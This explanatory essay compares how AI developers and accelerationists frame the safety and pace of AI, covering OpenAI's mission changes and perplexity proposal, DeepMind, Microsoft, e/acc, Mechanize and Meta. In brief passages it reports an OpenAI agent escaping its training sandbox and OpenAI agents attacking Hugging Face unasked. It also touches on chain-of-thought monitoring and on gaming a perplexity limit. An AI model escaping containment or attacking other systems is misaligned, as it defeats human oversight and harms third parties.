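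OpenAI itself would have to judge whether the trigger had been met, based on how likely the rival is to succeed, whether it will get there first and whether it shares the right values. Suppose OpenAI gave Anthropic, an obvious candidate, a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 65% chance. Anthropic would pass the suggested threshold, but OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was not ahead. Both companies would keep competing, in the kind of close race that worried OpenAI in 2018. The promise is easiest to apply when one careful developer has a long lead, but that developer has less need for its rivals to stop. Two large competitors that agreed to stop competing might also face antitrust scrutiny.

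In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since removed the cap. The clause was still on its website in June 2026, but the new guiding principles it published that April do not repeat the promise, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. It is unclear which document takes precedence.

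### The word "safely"

American nonprofits state their mission in an annual tax filing. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI's latest filing no longer mentioned safety. Gioino (2026) then compared OpenAI's filings in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

| Tax year | Stated aim | Safety wording | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
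|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | Included |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and responsibly deploy "safe AI technology" | Included |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "Safely" in the aim, and "safe AI technology" as before | Included |
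| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None | Absent |

Gioino writes that every earlier filing contained "safely", but among the texts in the same article, only those for 2022 and 2023 contain it. The 2024 wording was already in the Charter, whose mission never included "safely". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the same phrase from the company's Articles of Incorporation. OpenAI had used two versions of its mission for years and kept the shorter one. It says that the words changed to serve the same goal, which it planned to reach primarily by trying to build safe AGI.

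Ebrahim believes the change signals that OpenAI now puts profit above safety, and that it will be harder to hold the company's boards accountable for safety. The missing word is weak evidence for the first claim, since OpenAI still discusses safety elsewhere. The second is better supported because boards answer for the mission as written. That wording has mattered more since 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring but required directors to consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security.

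OpenAI's removal of the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from its stated mission deserved more attention. In late 2024 OpenAI accepted $6.6 billion in funding that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company, in which investors could own shares with no cap on profits. The phrase would have been hard to defend after that, and OpenAI removed it only once it had changed its business.

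### The case for gradual release

OpenAI says that the safest way to introduce powerful AI is to release it in stages, which it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that developers cannot foresee every fault in a laboratory, so they learn from use. It also argues that governments and the public need direct experience of AI before they can adapt to it or regulate it well, and that mistakes do less harm while systems are weak. OpenAI also preferred to start early, because a developer that waited might later have enough spare computing power to make a sudden jump in capability.

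The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 provides evidence both for and against this argument. It got governments and ordinary voters discussing AI within months, as OpenAI had hoped. But the commercial race that followed has left less time to learn from each model before the next one arrives. OpenAI kept the policy in its 2026 principles, arguing that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability".

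Gradual release does little about dangers that arise before release. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from the sandbox, or closed environment, where the company was training it. Because this happened during training, the public could not have learned about the danger by using the model.

OpenAI gave two reasons for taking such risks in its 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*: superintelligence would lead to a much better world, and stopping anyone from creating it would be risky and difficult. The second reason resembles Anthropic's claim that powerful AI is coming regardless, but the first would still apply if every other developer stopped. OpenAI also wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that it did not yet know how they could do so.

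### Limits on superintelligence relative to people

On 30 November 2026, the same day Amodei published his second essay on pacing, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They believe AI should give people as much power as possible over their own lives and leave them in control of the future. For this reason, they want both to keep building smarter AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

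They propose two principles for the whole industry. The first is a set of limits on superintelligence that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. According to NDTV Profit (2026), OpenAI wants these limits because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. People who cannot follow a system's reasoning have to take its advice on trust, even if its goals match theirs. These limits go further than OpenAI's Charter, which raised concerns about unsafe AGI but set no limit on how intelligent a safe AGI could be.

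Under the second principle, a developer must show it has adequate safeguards before it passes each new threshold of capability. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. It says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

Altman called this an unnatural position for him to be excited about. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote on X. He and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Most could make it without changing their plans, since none plans to surrender control. The commitment would bind OpenAI more tightly if the company had described signs of losing control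 that would appear while there was still time to stop.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman's essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Altman and Brockman say common rules are needed because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, and they cite what OpenAI lost by pausing in September. By that reasoning, cautious companies would still fall behind under a rule with no penalty, because others could ignore it.

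### Perplexity as a yardstick

To measure progress towards a threshold, OpenAI proposes perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is low when the model has given high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of two tokens:

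- Model A gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, so its perplexity is √(2 × 8) = 4.
- Model B gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, so its perplexity is √(2 × 2) = 2.

On average, Model A's uncertainty is equal to that of a choice among four equally likely options, and Model B's to that of a choice between two. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of the number of options, which is about 1.39 for Model A and 0.69 for Model B.

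OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had made the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mostly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a vast body of data, and that later techniques bring this intelligence out. New abilities therefore appear as prediction improves, and developers often do not know in advance what they will be.

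He supported this with scores that OpenAI had kept private. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. In the clearest case, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another when it moved to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects another leap between 0.68 and 0.7. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity would fall from about 2.7 to 2.0 between the first ChatGPT and that leap.

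Pachocki fears that AI could start a series of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", and that these advances could come faster than researchers can improve monitoring methods. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they reach a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The industry would then set the next limit in the same way.

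He admits four weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes:

- Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that floor, small gains in perplexity would mean larger leaps in intelligence.

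*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2, although both models give the whole word the same probability. OpenAI employees correctly replied that developers can easily adjust for this, but rivals would first have to agree on the adjustment.

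The third weakness is more serious. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have done little to slow the models that followed. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman also warned that a developer could deliberately worsen its score while barely harming the abilities it wanted. He prefers limits on computing power.

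Perplexity is also a poor measure for OpenAI's first principle, which concerns AI's ability relative to people. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next token better than humans did. Models passed people on this measure long before they posed a threat to human control, so a perplexity score cannot show how far ahead of people a model is. It might still show when a model is likely to have abilities that nobody has tested for, which is how Pachocki uses it.

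Pachocki gave no number for the first limit and no date for agreeing on it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. He forecasts new abilities in the range of 0.68 to 0.7 but does not propose that range as a ceiling. He also did not say who would verify that a developer had reached the milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Amodei's proposed law also lacks numbers, but it would at least have a regulator to enforce any limits.

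OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing the figures, which show rivals how its pretraining has progressed. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that measures what AI models can do, welcomed the figures and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have been less enthusiastic. According to PYMNTS, DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief says different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

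### Google DeepMind and the pace of AI

Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Demis Hassabis used to describe the company's plan more boldly, as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. If AI can help cure diseases and find new sources of energy, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. DeepMind has unusually good evidence for the benefits. Its AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists once spent years working out one at a time, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

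Hassabis has also urged caution for years. He told *Time* in 2023 that he was against moving fast and breaking things, and he signed that year's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. At Davos in January 2026, he said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society. When an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he said he thought so. Amodei, by contrast, opposes a general pause.

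After ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and said the merger would accelerate its progress. This is consistent with Hassabis's position, because he says he wants everyone to slow down together, but his preference has no effect on Google until others agree.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google's AI Principles of 2018 were much more specific. Thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract under which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published seven aims for its AI, such as avoiding unfair bias, together with four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

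- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose breaches international law and human rights

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles.

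In February 2025 Google replaced the principles and dropped the list. It now promises to proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies should work with governments that share their values to support national security.

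Someone who thinks that democracies need good weapons could reasonably support this change, since they may find it irresponsible for the best engineers to refuse to build them. But the new rule is harder for an employee or a journalist to check, because they would have to know how Google had weighed the benefits against the risks, not just whether it was building weapons.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

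Microsoft set out its position in November 2025, shortly after a new agreement with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI independently. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", by which he means very advanced AI that always serves people. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI. He wants systems that tackle particular problems and stay within limits. His examples include medical diagnosis, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone.

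The idea rules out highly autonomous AI with no fixed bounds, even if it would be more capable. Suleyman's reason, which some of the industry's critics would accept, is that nobody knows how to contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. A month later he said that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape human control. He also opposes AI that seems conscious, because he fears that people would campaign for its rights.

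OpenAI wants to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, while Suleyman mainly wants to limit its scope and independence. He would therefore welcome a system far better than any doctor at diagnosis if it did only that. His approach is easier to apply to a medical tool than to an AI companion, which has to handle whatever its user brings up. Customers also pay for agents that work for long periods without supervision, and Suleyman has not said how much autonomy is too much.

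Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, according to Gioino, so it stands to profit from the general superintelligence that its own team has renounced.

### Does "benefit all of humanity" exclude anything?

OpenAI does not specify in its Charter whether its mission requires AGI to leave every person better off or only to do more good than harm overall. Almost any version of AGI would fail the first standard, because someone will lose a job or a business. The second standard rules out very little, because a company that expects enormous benefits can use them to justify large risks.

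On either reading, the mission excludes some ends, such as AGI that serves only shareholders or a dictator. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* is more explicit, opposing the concentration of power among a few companies, governments or individuals. The mission is much less specific about means. Under it, OpenAI has both shared and withheld research, capped investors' profits and then removed the cap, and raced to build smarter models while asking for limits on them.

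The best defence of a broad mission is that nobody could have written the right detailed one in 2015. OpenAI said in its first tax filings that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. Many people who worry about terrorism would now be alarmed if it did so. A broad mission let OpenAI change its methods as it learned more, and a company bound to its first ideas about safety might have become more dangerous.

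A broad mission can also have legal force. The Not For Private Gain letter based its case on the purpose in OpenAI's Articles of Incorporation and asked the two attorneys general to protect it. They had a say because the law requires a charity to pursue its stated purpose. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Google's weapons pledge was far more precise than OpenAI's mission, but no official had comparable power to enforce it, and Google could drop it by publishing a new page.

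## What do accelerationists believe, and which AI developers agree with them?

Accelerationists believe that technological progress, including AI, should go as fast as possible and that restraint does more harm than good. Followers of effective accelerationism (e/acc) base this belief on physics and on how markets adapt. Marc Andreessen relies more on economics and on the lives AI could save. A few companies openly want maximum speed, but no frontier developer has adopted e/acc as its position.

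### The thermodynamic argument

An anonymous account named Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, introduced the e/acc movement in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The movement drew wider attention later that year. In December 2023, *Forbes* revealed that the account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. He wanted a cultural counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements", according to the notes to a podcast by the investor Joe Lonsdale.

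Verdon and an anonymous co-author, bayeslord, set out the philosophy in July 2022 in Jezos's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their argument has five steps:

1. Matter that receives a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture and use more of it. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Life is one such form. Organisms that copy themselves well use more energy, so evolution is a special case of the same process.
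3. Intelligence speeds this up, because a thinking creature can spot new resources within its own lifetime.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
5. People should help the process along. Verdon calls this following the "will of the universe".

AI matters in this scheme because smarter systems find and use more energy, and those systems need not be human. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. He responds to the fear that these new minds might feel nothing by saying that evolution would favour conscious ones, but he offers no evidence. Someone who cares about people rather than intelligence in general could accept all the physics and still reject the goal.

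### Does the physics support it?

England built on a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It concerns systems that exchange heat with their surroundings, and compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^ΔS

Here ΔS is the entropy the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. Entropy rises when useful energy turns into waste heat. A process that produces 3 units is about 20 (e³) times as likely as its reverse. Everyday events produce vastly more, which is why billiard balls that have rolled to a stop never start moving again by themselves.

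England used this result to compare the likelihood of two possible outcomes. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds four influences in his equation. An outcome is more likely if it is close to thermal equilibrium, if it could easily turn back into the starting state, if the routes to it dissipate a lot of energy on average, and if they do so consistently. Verdon's argument requires the third influence, average dissipation, to outweigh the others. The post accepts England's derivation but gives examples in which average dissipation does not determine which outcome is more likely.

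A tree and a patch of bare soil, for example, turn roughly equal amounts of sunlight into heat, so dissipation gives the tree no advantage. Mercury receives about as much total solar energy as Earth and has no life. Whether life appears depends on details of chemistry and temperature that the equation doesn't specify. The theory also applies only to systems with an outside source of energy, and the universe as a whole has no known outside source. A comment under *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes England's own 2015 warning that this should seem "too simple an idea to be true".

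Step 5 would have a problem even if the physics were right, because a law of nature describes what tends to happen and implies nothing about what people should do without a value judgment. For most of history, a large share of infants died of natural causes, yet few people think doctors were wrong to intervene. It is also unclear why the universe would need people's help. Studio Dirt quotes another e/acc manifesto's claim that technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". If so, campaigning for it is pointless, but if people can slow AI down, the tendency is too weak to settle whether they will.

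Verdon has replied that cultures compete, so the values that survive will be those that favour growth. This is a prediction about which values will be common, but a value can become common without being right, for example because a conquering empire spread it.

Accelerationists could repair the argument by adding the premise that more life, intelligence and prosperity are good, which many of their opponents would accept. But the thermodynamics would then add little to the argument, and accelerationists would have to show that developing AI faster produces more of these things than developing it carefully.

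### Variety, markets and central control

Verdon tries to show this in his account of markets. He cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. If two companies start at the same size, and one stays that size while the other grows by 20% a year, together they grow by 10% in the first year. The faster company then makes up about 54.5% of the total, so in the second year they grow by 10.9%. If both had grown by 10% a year, their combined growth would have stayed at 10%. Verdon concludes that rules which make companies behave alike slow down progress.

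He also doubts that regulators can know enough to regulate well. He argues that they see only part of what is happening, that information is lost as it moves up a hierarchy, and that any model of the economy simple enough for people to understand will leave out too much. He adds that corruption at the top spreads everywhere. Andreessen makes a similar point by citing the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers.

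This is a good argument against planning an economy, but a much weaker one against banning one dangerous thing. Governments banned lead in petrol without having to predict the oil market. Anyone who thinks society is too chaotic to slow down safely should also doubt that they can foresee the results of speeding it up.

Fisher's theorem has limits here too. Fitness in the theorem means growth, and a company can grow while others bear the damage it does. Variety also improves a population only if the population survives its failures. Companies can learn from a rival's bankruptcy, but not from a failure that kills everyone.

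### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) put Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top of his list of "patron saints", but his argument starts from economics. He writes that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are starting to shrink and resources are limited, he argues, technology is the only lasting source of growth. He counts "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the slogans of a sixty-year campaign against technology.

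Andreessen's views are friendlier to human beings than Verdon's. He wants the human population to grow to 50 billion or more, and he insists that "all the machines work for us". He also thinks nearly everyone gains from new technology, citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture about 2% of the value they create, which leaves 98% for society.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) worry more about this trust in markets than about the trust in technology. They accuse accelerationists of wanting an eighteenth-century economic system to manage twenty-first-century technology. They prefer an economy that does not aim at growth. Few governments share that preference, but one can accept the criticism without the remedy. Nordhaus's estimate shows that benefits spread far beyond the company that creates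 them, and harms can spread the same way. A developer that risks a catastrophe would bear only a tiny part of the harm, so the market gives it too little reason to be careful.

Andreessen's promise about jobs is also stronger than the theory behind it. He writes that comparative advantage guarantees high employment however capable technology becomes. Comparative advantage is the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying from others, because their own time is limited. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant is still better off practicing law and paying the assistant to type. The principle implies that people could still sell their work, but not that they would earn enough to live on. If an AI system can do an hour of a person's work for a dollar, that person may earn no more than a dollar an hour.

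### What does a year's delay cost?

Andreessen argues on moral grounds that slowing AI "will cost lives". He calls deaths that a blocked AI system would have prevented "a form of murder". Few people would call it murder whenever someone could have saved a stranger and did not. The claim that slowing AI would lead to deaths is still worth taking seriously, and it can be worked through with illustrative numbers.

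About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion or so people now alive. The delay would therefore save lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 6 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.07 percentage points.

| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
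|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6 million lives | 0.073 percentage points |
| AI would prevent half of deaths, for example by slowing ageing | 30 million lives | 0.37 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth, but the delay postpones only a quarter of the benefit | 1.5 million lives | 0.018 points |
| As in the first row, counting years of life: 15 for each death prevented, 40 for each person alive | 90 million years | 0.027 points |

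The third row matters for the proposals made in 2026. A limit on training more powerful general models would delay only part of the benefit, because hospitals and drug companies could keep using the AI they already have.

Whether a year of delay could achieve such a cut depends on the initial risk. A year of safety work would have to remove less than a hundredth of a 10% risk but nearly three quarters of a 0.1% risk, and the latter is hardly plausible. For people who count future generations, a far smaller cut would justify the delay. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, for someone who values future lives equally, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

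Accelerationists dispute the calculation in two main ways. Some put the risk near zero. In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is not a living thing with an evolved urge to survive. Others argue that delay has its own dangers, because it leaves the world exposed for longer to pandemics that AI might help stop, and a less careful country might take the lead. If a year's delay cut the risk from AI by 0.2 points but raised other extinction risks by 0.15, the net gain would be 0.05 points, below the threshold in the first row.

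The second objection is better because those who make it accept the method and dispute the numbers. It also makes the answer depend on the kind of delay, since one country's pause might raise the risk from its rivals unless they all joined it.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin proposed an intermediate view in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does great harm, but he thought AI was different because it might end human control or human life. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted to speed up protective technologies ahead of those that help attackers. His examples included vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true online.

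Buterin shares the accelerationists' distrust of central power. He does not want a single company or a world government to control AI to keep everyone safe, and he hopes that good defences would make such control less necessary.

His plan requires people to tell defence from attack, which is often difficult. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the criminal who exploits them. Someone also has to pay for the defences. Cleaner air in public buildings protects everyone who enters, including people who didn't pay for it, so private companies will probably supply too little of it.

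In January 2025 Buterin went beyond defence and suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if milder measures, such as liability, proved insufficient. They would do this using chips that stop working without regular approval from several international bodies. By November 2026 he was arguing that a frontier company should stop unilaterally. He still wants most technology to go faster and agrees with the accelerationists on vaccines, but he is much closer to their opponents on superintelligence.

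### Which developers openly agree?

Verdon's own company, Extropic, is the clearest example of a company aligned with e/acc. Bankless, a podcast that interviewed him under both names, introduces him as a founding father of e/acc and the founder of Extropic. Extropic designs chips that use natural electrical noise to generate the random samples that many AI methods rely on, and it hopes they will use far less energy than today's chips. It announced its first funding in December 2023 under the title "Extropic assembles itself from the future", which echoes the philosopher Nick Land, whom both Verdon and Andreessen credit. More efficient chips would serve the e/acc goal of getting more intelligence from the same energy. But Extropic makes hardware and does not train frontier models.

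Mechanize holds a similar position. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded it in 2025 after working at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Their launch announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, promised data and simulated workplaces "that will enable the full automation of the economy". Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) reports that Besiroglu told an audience in San Francisco he wanted this to happen "as fast as possible". *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, says that most technology executives used to claim AI would help workers, not replace them.

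Mechanize sells practice environments, in which an AI agent attempts a task and receives a score that guides its training. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* explains that existing environments often lack internet access, realistic software and other agents to work with. The company began with software engineering, which divides easily into separate tasks.

Mechanize's founders think the wealth from automation will outweigh the loss of jobs, so they want automation to replace human workers. Andreessen also wants maximum speed, but he says this replacement will never come, because he expects technology to increase the need for human work. Mowshowitz says the founders believe AGI is relatively far off and expect its problems to be easy to solve. He thinks they are wrong, but says starting Mechanize made sense given those beliefs.

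Safety campaigner Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor over the launch. Fortune reports that other critics asked whether Epoch's research had been helping companies build more capable AI all along.

In an October 2025 essay, "The future of AI is already written", Mechanize argued that full automation will come whatever any one company does. It claimed that people discover technologies in a largely fixed order, and noted that separate societies have often made the same inventions. On this view, the only real choice is whether to hurry the change or wait for someone else to bring it about. Drago rejects this in *Technocalvinism* and, like Buterin, argues that people can choose which technologies to develop first. In a LessWrong post, Jan Kulveit objects that humanity may get better at coordinating, and that a well-coordinated civilisation could choose its path.

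Andreessen's manifesto contains a good example in support of Drago and Kulveit's argument. Andreessen complains that fear and regulation stopped the United States from building the thousand nuclear power plants that President Nixon wanted. If he is right, the country held back a valuable technology for half a century, even though other countries had it and there was money to be made. AI may be harder to hold back, because software is easier to copy than a reactor, but training a frontier model still takes large data centres and specialised chips.

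No frontier developer has declared support for e/acc. Altman once told Beff Jezos on Twitter that "you cannot outaccelerate me", but a joke is weak evidence of a company's position, and by 2026 he was asking for limits on superintelligence. Meta and xAI hold positions that do not match the e/acc texts. Who invests in a company is also weak evidence of its position. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, both backed Mechanize, while Andreessen's firm invested in Safe Superintelligence. These investors may have liked the founders or expected a profit.

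A company can oppose a particular law without being accelerationist. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models, and argued that the federal government should make such rules. A company may think a law is badly written, would cost too much or is being passed by the wrong government. An accelerationist objects to the restraint itself, so you can tell them apart by asking what rule the company would accept instead. Critics doubt that the beliefs matter much. The technology writer Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, regards both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin philosophical cover for what the industry wanted to do anyway.

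### How accelerationists answered the calls to slow down

By 2026 the movement had become less visible. Justen writes that fewer people identify with e/acc than at its peak in 2024, and that the "tech right" around President Trump absorbed much of its spirit. On 1 January 2026, Andreessen's firm re-released the 2023 podcast *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. This suggests the firm still stood by the argument at the time, although the re-release came months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

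Jensen Huang opposed the September calls for a slowdown, but he has an obvious commercial reason to want AI companies to keep buying Nvidia's chips, and a person can oppose a slowdown without accepting anything in Verdon's *Notes*. Other opponents repeated the accelerationist charge that large companies want regulation to crush their rivals.

Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones. Amodei's proposed law would cover only frontier companies, which spares most start-ups, though a newcomer would face the full cost once it reached the frontier. But the accusation is about the motives of the people who gave the warning, and a company that profits from a rule can still be right about the danger.

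The Hugging Face attack is a bigger problem for Andreessen's claim that fear of AI is a category error. OpenAI's agents were not alive and had no evolved urge to survive, yet they attacked another company unasked. An accelerationist could reply that nobody died, that engineers learned from the failure, and that it gave every developer a reason to buy better security. That reply is consistent with Verdon's case for variety, and it holds as long as failures stay small enough to recover from. To answer Amodei's warning about a more capable swarm, accelerationists would need to show that defences will improve faster than the agents do.

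## Which company positions do not fit on a line from safety to acceleration?

Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each centre their public values on something other than speed or risk. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, writes mostly about who will hold power over AI. Elon Musk founded xAI to seek truth. The French company Mistral wants customers and countries to depend less on a few American suppliers, and the founder of China's DeepSeek talks about curiosity and original research. The first three companies' views on the pace of AI follow from these concerns, while DeepSeek says little about pace.

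### Meta's balance of power

In July 2024 Meta published the weights of its largest model yet, Llama 3.1, with a letter by Zuckerberg called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". (Companies often call open weights "open source", although they usually keep the training data to themselves.) One of his reasons was commercial. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Meta also earns its money from advertising, so it loses less than OpenAI would by giving a model away. His safety argument was that governments and large companies have more computing power than criminals, so they can keep criminals in check if everyone has similar models.

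A year later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg promised everyone an AI that knows them well and helps them reach their own goals. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". He also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, Nolan (2025) took this as a hint that Meta might publish less.

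Zuckerberg (2026) called access to superintelligence the defining question of the age in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a Wall Street Journal article of 28 July, and expanded the argument on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He reasons that people disagree about how to live, so no single superintelligence could be good to all of them, however well its makers aligned it. Safety therefore has to come from people and institutions checking one another, as they do in a democracy, which requires superintelligence to be widely distributed. He expects that courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer, whereas if only one person had one, that person would win cases they ought to lose.

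The lawyer example works because a trial has two sides and a judge, and a better lawyer helps either side about equally. Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where he expects defenders to repair systems faster than attackers can break them. He is less sure about biology, and proposes to control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of new treatments and change course if harmful cases appear. Changing course at that point assumes that the first case will be small enough to learn from.

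Zuckerberg also raises a difficulty for his own theory. An AI that improves itself might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power, he writes, and so outweigh everyone else combined. At that rate, an AI with 1% of the world's computing power would outweigh the other 99%. He answers that Meta and like-minded companies should build enough capacity to stay competitive at self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's goals. But if they gave self-improvement 10% of their capacity and only that part became 100 times as efficient, it would have about 11 times as much intelligence as the 90% serving people. People would keep a majority only if the improvements reached their own agents quickly, and Zuckerberg does not explain what would ensure that.

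Zuckerberg uses "alignment" to mean that an agent shares its user's goals, not the company's. He argues that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so once billions of people use them, developers must have solved alignment. But popularity is poor evidence of alignment, since billions of people use products that they think waste their time. An agent that books flights honestly for years also has not faced a situation where it could gain a lot by deceiving its user.

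Zuckerberg sounds like an accelerationist when he warns that delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. But his concern is who ends up with power, and that concern also leads him to support some limits. He wants developers to give the government early versions of their models so that it can secure critical systems, and he has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. However, he controls most of the votes that elect those directors, which weakens the check.

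Platformer points out that his policy requests suit Meta's business. Faster construction of data centres, export controls on chips for Chinese rivals and looser rules on training data would all help the company. Legal protection for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) would also help, because Meta could then train its models on the outputs of stronger ones.

### Which models Meta keeps closed

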